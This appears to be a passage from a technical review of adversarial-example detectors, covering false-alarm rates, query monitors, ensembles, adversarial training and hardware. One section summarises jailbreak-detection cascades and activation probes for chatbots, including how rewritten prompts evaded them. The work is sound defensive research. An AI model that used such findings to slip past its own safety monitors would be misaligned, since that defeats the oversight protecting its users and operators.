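A detector with 90% accuracy might catch 80% of attacks with no false alarms, or it might catch every attack but flag 20% of ordinary images. An operator could use the first detector, but the second would raise 200,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives a million inputs a day.

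Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector and found that it caught 99% of examples from simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. When they trained it on a stronger attack, the best version they obtained had a detection rate of 81% and a false alarm rate of 28%. Metzen and colleagues' measure would make this version look tolerable, with an accuracy of 76.5%, although it flags more than a quarter of ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner conclude that testing on weak attacks gives a biased picture of a defence.

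A detector trained on one attack may not detect another. Metzen and colleagues tested this on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. A detector trained on the fast gradient sign method was 89% accurate when tested on the same attack. Its accuracy was 61% on DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest boundary between classes, where guessing would give 50%. A detector trained on DeepFool was 81% to 88% accurate on all five attacks in the test. On CIFAR-10, however, where the classifier was different, detectors trained on DeepFool did not generalise well to other attacks.

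Similarly, detectors trained on small alterations usually recognised larger ones from the same attack, while those trained on large alterations often missed small ones. In one odd exception, a detector trained on the weakest version of an iterative attack on ImageNet did no better than guessing, yet a detector trained on a version three times as strong judged 78% of the weak examples correctly. The weak examples must therefore have contained a detectable pattern that the first detector had failed to learn. Metzen and colleagues suggest that its optimisation got stuck. An operator whose trained detector fails thus can't be sure whether the attack is undetectable or the training went wrong.

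Later designs attach more networks to the classifier. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) describes one with a detector on every intermediate layer, and reports average accuracies of 92.74% and 90.53% on two image collections across four attacks. The same caution about accuracy applies here. Training without adversarial examples, as in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, avoids dependence on known attacks.

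### Comparing activations with those of ordinary data

The operator of a deployed classifier usually has plenty of ordinary inputs and few or no recorded attacks. Another family of detectors therefore measures how far an input's activations lie from those of ordinary data. These detectors differ in the distance measure they use.

The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much each activation normally varies. Let $h$ be the vector of activations that an input produces at some layer, $\mu_c$ the average vector for ordinary inputs of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. The distance is

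$$d_c(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)}$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which vary independently around zero with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input with activations (10, 0) has a distance of 1, because 10 is only one standard deviation for the first activation. An input with activations (0, 5) has a distance of 5, even though it is closer to the centre in ordinary geometry. A detector computes the distance to the nearest class average and raises an alarm if that distance is too large. This works best if the activations of each class form a single cloud around their average. If a class contains two very different kinds of normal input, such as road signs photographed by day and by night, its average could resemble neither.

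Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) needs no class averages. It looks at how an input's nearest neighbours are spread out. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the distances from the input to its $k$ nearest ordinary neighbours, in order, a common estimate is

$$\text{LID} = -\left( \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{r_i}{r_k} \right)^{-1}$$

The estimate is about 1.7 for neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and about 9 for neighbours at 3.1, 3.5, 3.8 and 4. In the second case, all the neighbours are far from the input and at similar distances. This is typical of a point that has moved out of the region where ordinary data lie, and adversarial examples tend to have high values. The detector computes the estimate at several layers.

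Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *NIC*, went further and trained models of what normally happens at each layer and between layers. They call these regularities invariants, after the conditions that programmers write into software to catch corrupted states. NIC trains only on ordinary inputs, in these steps:

1. Run ordinary training images through the classifier and record the activations at every layer.
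2. For each layer, train a one-class model, which learns the region that ordinary activations occupy. This gives the "value invariants".
3. For each layer, add a small output layer that guesses the final class from the features available at that point.
4. For each pair of neighbouring layers, train a one-class model on their two guesses together. This gives the "provenance invariants".
5. When a new input arrives, compute how well it fits all of these models, and let a final one-class model decide whether to raise an alarm.

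Step 4 relies on the fact that guesses normally change in plausible ways from layer to layer. Ma and colleagues give the example of a classifier for birds, bats and dogs. It may well guess "bat" at an early layer and "bird" at the next, since both animals have wings, but a jump from "dog" to "bird" would be strange. Such a jump suggests that something in the image has disrupted the usual computation.

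The two kinds of invariant work best against different attacks. On CIFAR-10, the value invariants alone caught every example made with the fast gradient sign method, which changes all pixels slightly, and the provenance invariants alone caught 52%. For a Carlini-Wagner attack that changes a few pixels a lot, the provenance invariants caught 98% and the value invariants 63%. Together they caught 100% of the examples from the first attack and 98% from the second.

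However, their false alarms add up. On CIFAR-10, the provenance invariants alone had a false alarm rate of 2.6% and the value invariants 1.2%, and the complete detector's rate was the sum, 3.8%. The same holds for Ma and colleagues' results on MNIST (1.8% and 1.9%, together 3.7%) and ImageNet (5.8% and 1.4%, together 7.2%). The two parts evidently flag different ordinary images.

Ma and colleagues tested NIC on 13 classifiers against 11 attacks, with 100 adversarial examples per attack and classifier. They also tested LID and feature squeezing. The table shows their results for NIC and LID, but Xu and colleagues' own results for feature squeezing. Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false alarm rate. The ranges for NIC cover different classifiers and attacks, and the other detection rates are averages.

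| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 98% / 4.0% | 85% / 4.9% | 86% / 8.3% |
| LID | 93% / 4.4% | 90% / 5.6% | 82% / 14.5% |
| NIC | 100% / 2.5–3.8% | 91–100% / 3.8–4.2% | mostly over 90% / 7.2–14.6% |

All three detectors raise more false alarms on ImageNet than on the smaller images. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the size of the ImageNet images and their varied content. Ordinary photographs differ so much that it is hard to define the range of normal inputs. Cameras and online services receive images that are more like ImageNet than like MNIST, so the right-hand column, which has the worst results, is the most relevant one for an operator.

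NIC's designers ran the comparison, and they had more reason to tune their own detector than its rivals. However, their figures for feature squeezing agree closely with those of Xu and colleagues, which is some reassurance. NIC takes more work to set up than feature squeezing because it needs a model for every layer and every pair of neighbouring layers. When run in parallel with the classifier on powerful servers, it added less than 10% to the running time for small images and 18% to 28% for ImageNet.

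Researchers have tried many other measurements. The designs cited in the review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) include detectors based on natural scene statistics, convolutional filter statistics and gradient size.

### Monitoring a stream of queries

All the detectors so far evaluate each input separately, so they are poorly suited to detecting trial-and-error attacks, in which most attempts fail to fool the classifier. On MNIST, feature squeezing flagged 20% of altered images that had failed to change the classifier's answer. If its decisions were independent, it would flag at least one of ten such images 89% of the time. But at a false alarm rate of 4%, it would also flag at least one of ten ordinary images 33% of the time, so an operator who blocked accounts at the first alarm would block a third of the honest customers who sent ten images each.

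A query monitor compares inputs with one another. Successive queries in an attack closely resemble each other, while honest users mostly send unrelated images. Comparing each new image with every stored image pixel by pixel would be too slow, so monitors such as Blacklight, published in 2022, compare short fingerprints of the images.

The fingerprints rely on a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short code. Identical data always give the same code, but a tiny change gives a completely different one. Hashing the whole image would therefore find only exact copies. To find near-copies, the monitor hashes many small pieces:

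1. Round the pixel values to a few coarse levels, so that very small changes mostly disappear.
2. Slide a window along the image and hash the group of values inside it at each position.
3. Keep a fixed number of these hashes, chosen by the same rule for every image, for example the 50 lowest. They are the image's fingerprint.
4. Look up each hash in a table of earlier fingerprints, and count how many it shares with any one earlier image.
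5. Flag the query if this count exceeds a threshold.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 overlapping groups of 20. If an attacker changes one value, at most 20 of the groups change, and a fingerprint of 50 hashes loses less than one hash on average. If the attacker instead changes every value by two levels out of 256, and the monitor rounds values into bands 50 levels wide, about 4% of the values move into a different band. A group keeps its hash only if none of its 20 values has moved, which has a probability of $0.96^{20}$, or about 44%. The two images would still share about 22 of their 50 hashes. Two unrelated photographs would typically share none, so a threshold of ten shared hashes would separate the cases well.

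The lookup takes about the same time no matter how many queries are in the table, which makes the method practical for a busy service. The operator also has to decide how long to keep old fingerprints. Keeping them longer helps connect attempts that an attacker has spread over days, but it also makes legitimate images more likely to match a stored fingerprint.

Blacklight's response to a match is to refuse the query. Since the table covers all accounts, opening a new account doesn't help the attacker.

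A query monitor flags an image for resembling an earlier one, not for looking strange, so its false alarms differ from those of the other detectors. A fixed security camera sends nearly the same picture thousands of times an hour, and a monitor would flag almost all of them. Innocent matches also occur when a user retries a failed upload, ten people submit the same popular picture, or product photographs have identical white borders. A dataset such as CIFAR-10 contains few near-copies, so the false alarm rate measured on it would be much lower than on a service that receives many.

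A match shows only that two inputs are similar. To judge how far an attack has progressed, a monitor also needs the classifier's outputs, as in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*.

### Thresholds on new data

Xu and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 5% and measured 8.3% on ImageNet. *PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem more directly. Its detector adds random noise to an image and measures the change in the classifier's raw class scores and in the attribution map, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to the answer. Like feature squeezing, PASA learns its thresholds from ordinary images only.

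On MNIST, noise changes the scores of altered images more than those of ordinary ones, but on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet it changes them less. Bhusal and colleagues attribute this difference to ordinary photographs often lying close to a boundary between classes, where a little noise has a large effect, while many altered ones lie far from any boundary. An operator who moved the detector to a new kind of image would therefore have to check both where to set the threshold and which side of it is suspicious.

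Bhusal and colleagues set the detector's thresholds to give false alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. They tested it on 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 altered images per attack, and repeated the test ten times with new samples. The table shows some of the detection rates. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an iterative attack that starts from a random point near the original image.

| Images and classifier | Attack | 1% | 5% | 10% |
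|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Carlini-Wagner | 82.2% | 97.8% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | Carlini-Wagner | 6.8% | 20.2% | 42.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 6.6% | 29.4% | 45.5% |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | Fast gradient sign | 29.5% | 56.7% | 79.0% |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the operator allows only a tenth as many false alarms, the detector loses none of its detections in the best case and more than four fifths of them in the worst. The first two rows have the same images and attack but different classifiers. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that deeper networks such as ResNet respond more strongly to noise, which gives the detector a stronger signal. A detection rate published for one classifier is therefore a poor guide for an operator using another, even on the same data.

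The percentages at the top of the table are target false alarm rates. Bhusal and colleagues write that a detector is very unlikely to have the same rate on test data as on the data used to set its threshold, and they measured the rate again on the test images. PASA did better than the other detectors on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but another noise-based detector had the lowest false alarm rates on CIFAR-100. MagNet had some very high detection rates on CIFAR-10 but raised many more false alarms than its thresholds were meant to allow, so a table that sorts detectors by target rate would make it look better than it was.

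PASA's own false alarm rate is also uncertain because Bhusal and colleagues describe the final decision in two ways. In one description, the detector rejects an image if either measure falls outside its normal range. In the other, it rejects an image only if both do. If each measure alone has a false alarm rate of 1%, the combined rate is between 1% and 2% under the "either" rule and at most 1% under the "both" rule. Anyone using the published thresholds would need to check which rule the software follows.

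The PASA experiments also show that an older detector can do badly in new conditions. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet classifier, with a threshold set for 5% false alarms, feature squeezing caught 0.9% of examples from a basic iterative attack that could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 levels. Flagging 5% of images at random would have caught about 5%. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, with another classifier and other attack settings, feature squeezing had caught 55% of basic iterative examples. A likely reason for the difference is that the stronger attack makes the classifier so confident of the wrong class that squeezing no longer changes its answer, as in the third row of the road-sign example.

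### What the benchmarks leave out

The test sets in these experiments contained about as many attacks as ordinary inputs, but attacks on a deployed service may be rare. None of the single-input detectors in this section had a false alarm rate on photographs low enough for most alarms to be real if one input in 10,000 were an attack, as in the earlier example.

The tests are also too small to show that a detector has reached such a rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary images, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 ordinary images with no false alarms. Xu and colleagues used about 500 per collection, and Bhusal and colleagues used 1,000 in each sample.

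The ordinary images were also easier to classify than those a deployed classifier receives. Bhusal and colleagues used only images that the classifier got right, and Ma and colleagues define a benign input as one that the classifier gets right. A deployed detector also receives ordinary inputs that are hard to classify, such as a blurred photograph or an object half out of the frame. These are likely to produce unusual activations and unstable answers, which the detectors treat as signs of an attack. If a classifier is wrong on 9% of ordinary images, as Metzen and colleagues' was, and a detector flags a third of those, they add three percentage points to the false alarm rate. Someone has to deal with these alarms, even if the operator may not mind an alarm on an input that the classifier would have got wrong anyway.

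Some of the attacks that Ma and colleagues used imitate changes that can also occur without an attacker. One adds black spots like those from dirt on a lens, and another makes the whole image lighter or darker. NIC caught every example of both, which is a good result if an attacker made the change. But Ma and colleagues did not report how often NIC flags ordinary photographs taken through a dirty lens or at dusk. If it reacts to the spots or the darkness themselves, it would raise false alarms in cars whose lenses get dirty on muddy roads. Feature squeezing caught only about 40% of the brightness attacks, which counts against it in the benchmark but might mean fewer false alarms in the evening.

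The images in a benchmark stay fixed, but a deployed classifier's inputs can change after the operator sets the detector's threshold, for example when the season changes or a supplier delivers a different camera. Suppose the detector's scores on ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution, and their average rises by half a standard deviation. A threshold set for a false alarm rate of 5% then gives 12.6%, one set for 1% gives 3.4%, and one set for 0.1% gives about 0.5%. The relative increase grows as the threshold gets stricter, from two and a half times the intended rate at 5% to nearly five times at 0.1%, and operators need strict thresholds when attacks are rare.

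## Experiments on strengthening and combining detectors

The single-input detectors tested on photographs raise too many false alarms for a service where attacks are rare. Engineers therefore try to strengthen them by combining several detectors, building one in steps that each correct earlier mistakes, or training one on attacks designed to evade it. Combining detectors lowers the false alarm rate most when they err on different inputs. Training against evasion made adaptive attackers much less successful in some experiments, but few of those experiments measured its effect on the false alarm rate.

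### Combination rules

Suppose an operator has three detectors, each of which catches 80% of attacks and flags 2% of ordinary inputs, and their errors are independent. Under the "any" rule, the operator raises an alarm if at least one detector fires. An ordinary input avoids an alarm only if all three let it through, so the combined false alarm rate is

$$1 - (1-0.02)^3 \approx 5.9\%$$

Under the "all" rule, an alarm is raised only when all three detectors fire, which happens on $0.02^3$, or 0.0008%, of ordinary inputs. The table also covers a majority vote and shows how each rule performs on the service from the earlier example, with one million inputs and 100 attacks a day.

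| Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 80% | 2% | 80 | about 20,000 |
| Any of the three | 99.2% | 5.9% | 99 | about 59,000 |
| At least two of the three | 89.6% | 0.12% | 90 | about 1,200 |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.0008% | 51 | about 8 |

The majority vote catches more attacks and raises fewer false alarms than a single detector, as long as the detectors' errors are independent. The "any" rule catches the most attacks, but partly because it raises more alarms. To bring its false alarm rate back to 2%, the operator would have to set each detector's rate to 0.67%, and each would then catch fewer attacks. Feature squeezing has this correction built in, because it sets one threshold for the largest of several scores.

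A weighted vote adds the detectors' scores instead of counting their alarms. The scores are often log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the detector's estimated probability of an attack. If two detectors give probabilities of 90% and 20%, their log-odds are 2.20 and −1.39. With equal weights, the average is 0.41, which corresponds to a probability of 60%. A strong score from one detector can therefore outweigh a weaker opposing score from another.

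The "any" rule can also arise inside a single detector. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes, small classifiers that read a language model's activations, on requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe scores every token (a word or part of a word) and then combines the scores. One version, which used the highest scores in the prompt, flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts but 82% of ordinary prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, presumably because a longer prompt has more chances of a stray high score. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt flagged 0.5% of the long ordinary prompts but missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. Averaging over windows of ten tokens and using the highest average gave 1.2% false alarms and 3.0% misses.

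### Correlated errors

Detectors often make mistakes on the same inputs. Suppose 2% of ordinary images are blurred, and each of the three detectors flags half of the blurred images and about 1% of the sharp ones. Each detector still has a false alarm rate of 2%, but the combined rates change.

| Rule | Independent errors | Errors linked by blur | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 5.9% | 4.7% | 2% |
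| At least two of the three | 0.12% | 1.0% | 2% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 0.25% | 2% |

Correlation slightly reduces false alarms under the "any" rule and greatly increases them under the other two. The "all" rule now gives 2,500 false alarms a day instead of eight. If the detectors instead never flag the same ordinary input, their false alarm rates add up under the "any" rule, as those of NIC's two parts did.

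Operators have to measure the success rate of a combined defense directly, because it can be higher or lower than it would be if the components failed independently. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) combined a detector with adversarially trained classifiers and counted a success whenever the classifier was right or the detector fired. The most robust classifier got 55.9% of attacked images right, and the detector caught 73.0% of attacks. If the two had failed independently, the combined success rate would have been 88.1%, but the measured rate was 83.1%. With two much weaker classifiers, the measured rates were three and six percentage points higher than independence predicted.

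One way to reduce correlation is to combine different kinds of detector. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a system that detects AI-generated images, rather than evasion, by feeding five scores from three detectors into boosted decision trees. The least diverse pair of scores came from two versions of the same network architecture, so the system had fewer than five independent scores. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) argues that adding members to an ensemble helps as long as each does better than guessing, but adding copies of the same detector can't help because they all vote the same way.

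An adaptive attacker can also make the detectors' misses coincide. If each detector misses 20% of ordinary attacks and the misses are independent, all three miss the same attack only 0.8% of the time. Under the "any" rule, an attacker who deliberately searches for an alteration that all three miss can succeed more often than that. Under the "all" rule, the attacker needs to fool only one detector.

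### A cheap detector before a costly one

In a cascade, a detector that needs little computation checks every input and passes only the suspicious ones to a detector that needs more. The cascade misses any attack that the first stage doesn't flag, but the operator can set that stage's threshold low, because a false alarm there uses some computation without yet affecting the user. Suppose the first stage flags 98% of attacks and 5% of ordinary inputs, and the second flags 90% of the attacks and 1% of the ordinary inputs it receives. The cascade then catches 88.2% of attacks and flags 0.05% of ordinary inputs, and the second detector runs on about one input in 20.

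Some of the lowest false alarm rates for combined detectors come from systems that protect chatbots against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic built a cascade whose first stage is a probe on the chatbot's activations and whose second stage is a separate small language model. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score is a weighted vote, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the second model.

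Cunningham and colleagues first tested combinations on about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, with every threshold set to flag 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The probe and the small language model together stopped more attacks than either alone. Combining two separate language models helped much less, and their scores were more strongly correlated. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

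They then trialed the cascade on live traffic for a month ("shadow deployment"). The table compares it with their earlier systems. A serious vulnerability here is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
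| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe and weighted vote | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% overall. On a service with a million exchanges a day, that would be about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged exchanges were real attacks, so false alarms could be anywhere up to 0.05% of traffic.

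The last system uses by far the least compute, but it flags more traffic than the cascade before it. Its lower vulnerability rate could also be due to chance, because testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts and would have expected about 1.7 at the previous cascade's rate. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate language models did, so its false alarms may mainly affect scientists and students.

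Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a cascade that uses two thresholds instead of one. It lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, raises an alarm if the score is above the upper one, and sends the prompt to a large language model if the score falls between them. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash 8% of the time gave a lower error than either the probe or Gemini alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Gemini on everything. The error bars overlap, though, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

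The error measure weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare, but it weights false alarms on harmless computer security questions less than missed attacks. The probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions, a difference that a single false alarm rate would hide. The probe also missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

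### Boosting and adversarial boosting

Boosting in the machine-learning sense, in which each new model trains on the errors of the earlier ones, usually combines decision trees. A decision tree sorts an input by a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is this pixel darker than 0.3?" Each tree ends in a number, and the sum of the numbers decides the class. If $f_{m-1}(x)$ is the sum after $m-1$ trees and $h_m(x)$ is the next tree, the update is

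$$f_m(x) = f_{m-1}(x) + \eta\, h_m(x)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size, such as 0.02.

The training procedure chooses $h_m$ to reduce the remaining errors. With the usual logistic loss, an example whose current score is 2 on the correct side of zero gets a weight of 0.12, and one whose score is 1 on the wrong side gets 0.73, so the next tree concentrates on the second example. In a boosted detector, the heavily weighted examples would include the ordinary inputs that still cause false alarms.

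*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier Anthropic paper on jailbreak detection, describes retraining detectors with extra harmless topics that a previous version had tended to refuse. Preliminary tests showed fewer false alarms. This is related to boosting but is not strictly boosting, because the new version replaces the old one instead of being combined with it.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, used boosting to make a classifier harder to evade. Their classifier told handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST images of 784 pixels. In "adversarial boosting", each round works as follows:

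1. For each of the 11,876 training images, change up to 28 pixels so that the current set of trees does as badly as possible.
2. Add the altered images to the original ones, with their correct labels.
3. Train the next tree on this doubled set.
4. Discard the altered images and make new ones against the enlarged set of trees.

Changing 28 pixels does not make a 2 look like a 6 to a person. Over 1,000 rounds, the trees were trained on more than 11 million altered images, although no round used more than 24,000 images in total.

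The hardened classifier misclassified 0.20% of ordinary test images, compared with 0.25% for the normal boosted trees. That is four errors instead of five on 1,990 images, so hardening does not appear to have reduced accuracy. Before hardening, the boosted trees were among the easiest models in the comparison to evade. Afterwards, an attacker trying to change as few pixels as possible had to change more than for any other model tested. *Taming Evasions in Machine Learning Based Detection Pipelines*, a Berkeley thesis that presents the same technique, describes the hardened trees as five times less susceptible to evasion than regular tree ensembles.

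The improvement applied only to attacks that change few pixels. The hardened trees were easier to evade than the original ones when Kantchelian and colleagues instead measured the total change across all pixels, the ordinary geometric distance or the largest change to any one pixel. Their result for few-pixel changes may also somewhat overstate the improvement. The program that searched for the smallest successful change could not finish on the hardened trees even after a day, so the reported sizes are the smallest it found in an hour, and smaller ones may exist.

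Adversarial boosting hardens a classifier but does not produce a separate detector. The trees classify every input as "2" or "6" and never flag one as an attack, so they have no false alarm rate. An engineer could use the method to harden a boosted-tree detector whose two classes are "attack" and "ordinary", but Kantchelian and colleagues did not test this.

### Training a detector against adaptive attackers

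A detector that is a neural network can also go through adversarial training. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) left the classifier unchanged and trained only the detector, a separate network that receives the same image. They tried six network designs as detectors on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photos.

Lapid and colleagues first trained each detector on ordinary images and on images altered with projected gradient descent. The detectors then separated the two groups almost perfectly, but they failed against an attacker who targeted the classifier and the detector together. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, these attacks succeeded on average 84% to 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98% on SVHN. Most detectors gave images from these attacks lower suspicion scores than ordinary images.

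The second round of training approximates the following problem, in which $g_\phi$ is the detector with parameters $\phi$, $\delta$ is an alteration no larger than $\epsilon$, and $L$ is the detector's error:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\phi(x+\delta),\ \text{attack}\big)\right]$$

The inner part of the problem finds the alteration the detector is worst at detecting, and the outer part adjusts the detector to detect it. A detector that flagged everything would solve this problem perfectly, so each training batch also contains an equal number of ordinary images. Lapid and colleagues made new altered images for every batch, optimising each one to fool both the classifier and the current detector, and trained the detector for 20 passes through the data.

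Afterwards, adaptive attacks succeeded on average 1% to 2% of the time on CIFAR-10 and almost never on SVHN. The highest success rate against any detector was 6%. The detectors also worked on attacks against classifiers other than the one used in their training, which would be useful to an operator who replaces the classifier but keeps the detector.

Lapid and colleagues fixed the false alarm rate at 5% before and after training, so these results do not show whether the training changed the number of false alarms. They did not report results at stricter thresholds. Their statement that the method does not reduce accuracy refers to the classifier, which they never changed. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) uses a stricter false alarm limit of 1% for detectors of malicious software packages. In one of its comparisons, adversarial training raised the detection rate by only about 1%.

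Tramèr's argument gives another reason for caution. On CIFAR-10, the 5% false alarm rate, roughly 1% of successful attacks and the classifier's ordinary error of about 7% add up to a failure rate of 13%. This would imply a classifier with 87% robust accuracy at half the attack size, which would be remarkable for a method that adds only one network. Lapid and colleagues tested with one attack that they had used in training and one closely related attack. They also took the fact that the attacker's search now stalled after a few steps as a sign of robustness. But a search can also stall because the detector's gradients have become less useful for finding attacks, and a different search might then still succeed.

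*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* proposes combining adversarial training with a weighted vote. The method alternates between training the detectors and training the component that assigns their weights, so that neither is left untrained for an attacker to target.

### Ensembles on five security datasets

Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024), in *CARE*, tested whether ensembles withstand adaptive attackers outside image recognition. They used five datasets of network intrusions, malware, malware traffic and Twitter spam, with 12 models and 15 attacks. They call the models "detectors" because the models look for malicious files or messages. These models are the classifiers being protected, and no separate component looks for evasion.

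The ensembles combined decision trees, neural networks or both. On the network data, one attack succeeded 99.7% of the time against a single decision tree but only 50.9% of the time against an ensemble of trees. Two other attacks succeeded more than 96% of the time against both that ensemble and the one that combined trees with neural networks. An attacker who adjusted the mixture of attacks to the model succeeded more than half the time against every ensemble.

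Ordinary adversarial training worked well against the attack used in training but often poorly against others. Zhang, Liu and Dong therefore compared three ways of training on several attacks at once. The first gives all attacks equal weight, and the second uses only the strongest attack on each input. The third, their own, searches for the attack weights that let the model withstand all attacks on as many inputs as possible. The table shows how often the trained model withstood the adaptive attacker.

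| Data | Equal weights | Strongest attack only | Searched weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusions | 4.9% | 3.9% | 98.2% |
| Twitter spam | 38.7% | 45.3% | 82.3% |
| Malware files | 14.7% | 0.6% | 91.0% |
| Android malware traffic | 48.7% | 55.3% | 83.3% |

The searched weights did much better on all four datasets. However, every figure in the table equals the model's result against the single attack that worked best on it, so the adaptive attacker did no better than someone who tried each known attack and kept the best. An attacker who invented a new method for the retrained model might do better.

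Zhang, Liu and Dong report how often the trained models still detect the original malicious inputs and how often they withstand attacks, but not how often they raise false alarms. A model that called everything malicious could score perfectly on both measures. For the models before adversarial training, the false alarm rate can be estimated from the published recall and F1 score, which combines recall with precision. If the test data had the same proportion of malicious traffic as the whole dataset, the ensemble of neural networks flagged about 15% of ordinary network traffic and the mixed ensemble about 2%. A single set of boosted trees had the same scores as the mixed ensemble, so combining it with other models had not reduced its false alarms.

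## Hardware prototypes that run a detector beside the classifier

A detector that runs the classifier several more times on each image, as feature squeezing does, takes more time and energy than the classification itself. A data centre can add servers to handle the extra work, but a camera has one small chip and often runs on a battery. Researchers have therefore designed hardware that runs detectors faster or with less energy. Designers often simplify the detector to fit this hardware, and that simplification, rather than the added speed, can change the false alarm rate.

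### What an accelerator does

A neural network mostly multiplies its inputs by stored weights and adds up the results, often billions of times per image. An ordinary processor does only a few of these multiplications at once. An accelerator contains a grid of small units that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total, so it does hundreds of multiplications at once.

The arithmetic takes little energy compared with fetching the numbers. Moitra, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023), in *RobustEdge*, give these values for 16-bit numbers on a simulated chip:

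| Operation | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Multiply two numbers and add the product to a total | 0.92 |
| Read a number from the unit's own small memory | 1.7 |
| Read a number from the chip's shared cache | 10 |
| Read a number from main memory | 184 |

One read from main memory takes as much energy as 200 multiplications, so designers try to read each weight once and use it many times. A detector makes this harder because its own weights also need space. If it uses the classifier's intermediate results, the chip also has to keep numbers that it would otherwise overwrite. Some detectors also sort numbers or generate random ones, and a grid of multipliers doesn't help with either task.

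Researchers can test a hardware design in simulation, where software calculates how long a planned chip would take. They can also load the design onto a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. The design then runs on physical hardware, though usually more slowly than on a chip built for it.

### Several copies of the classifier

In *DeepFense*, Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues (2017) run up to 16 "defenders" beside the classifier. One type is a copy of the classifier, trained further until its activations for each class cluster closely around a centre. It flags an input that lands too far from the centre of the predicted class. Another type rebuilds the image from small patches typical of that class and flags the image if the result is poor. Training requires only ordinary images. Rouhani and colleagues alter these images to disturb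 one copy, then train the next copy on them, so that a single alteration is less likely to fool every copy.

The system raises an alarm if the defenders' combined evidence implies at least a 50% probability of an attack. A flag from one reliable defender is enough, so this works much like the "any" rule, and the defenders' false alarms add up. The table shows results on MNIST against an attacker who knew about the defenders, with each defender's threshold set to strict or loose.

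| Defenders | Attacks stopped (strict) | False alarm rate (strict) | Attacks stopped (loose) | False alarm rate (loose) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 2.9% | 46% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 64% | 6.1% | 69% | 16.2% |
| 16 | 66% | 8.4% | 84% | 27.6% |

At the strict setting, going from four defenders to 16 stops another 2% of attacks, flags another 2.3% of ordinary images and takes four times the computation. If the 16 defenders erred independently at 2.9% each, their combined false alarm rate would be about 38%, so they evidently flag many of the same images. Still, a detector that flags more than a quarter of ordinary handwritten digits would be of little use on a busy service.

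Rouhani and colleagues ran the system on two FPGAs and estimated its power consumption with design software. They compared it with the same detector on two NVIDIA Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots and cameras. The cheaper FPGA processed 38 times as many images per joule as the older Jetson did on its ordinary processor, but only 2.7 times as many as the newer Jetson did with its graphics processor. Neither figure measures how much the detector adds to the resources needed to run the classifier.

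### Two networks on one chip

*DNNGuard*, which Wang, Hou and colleagues presented at the ASPLOS hardware conference in 2020, is a chip design for running existing detectors. Its accelerator can run the classifier and a detection network at the same time, and a scheduler divides the computing units between them. An ordinary processor core on the same chip does the steps that don't suit an accelerator. Because everything is on one chip, fewer intermediate results go to main memory and back.

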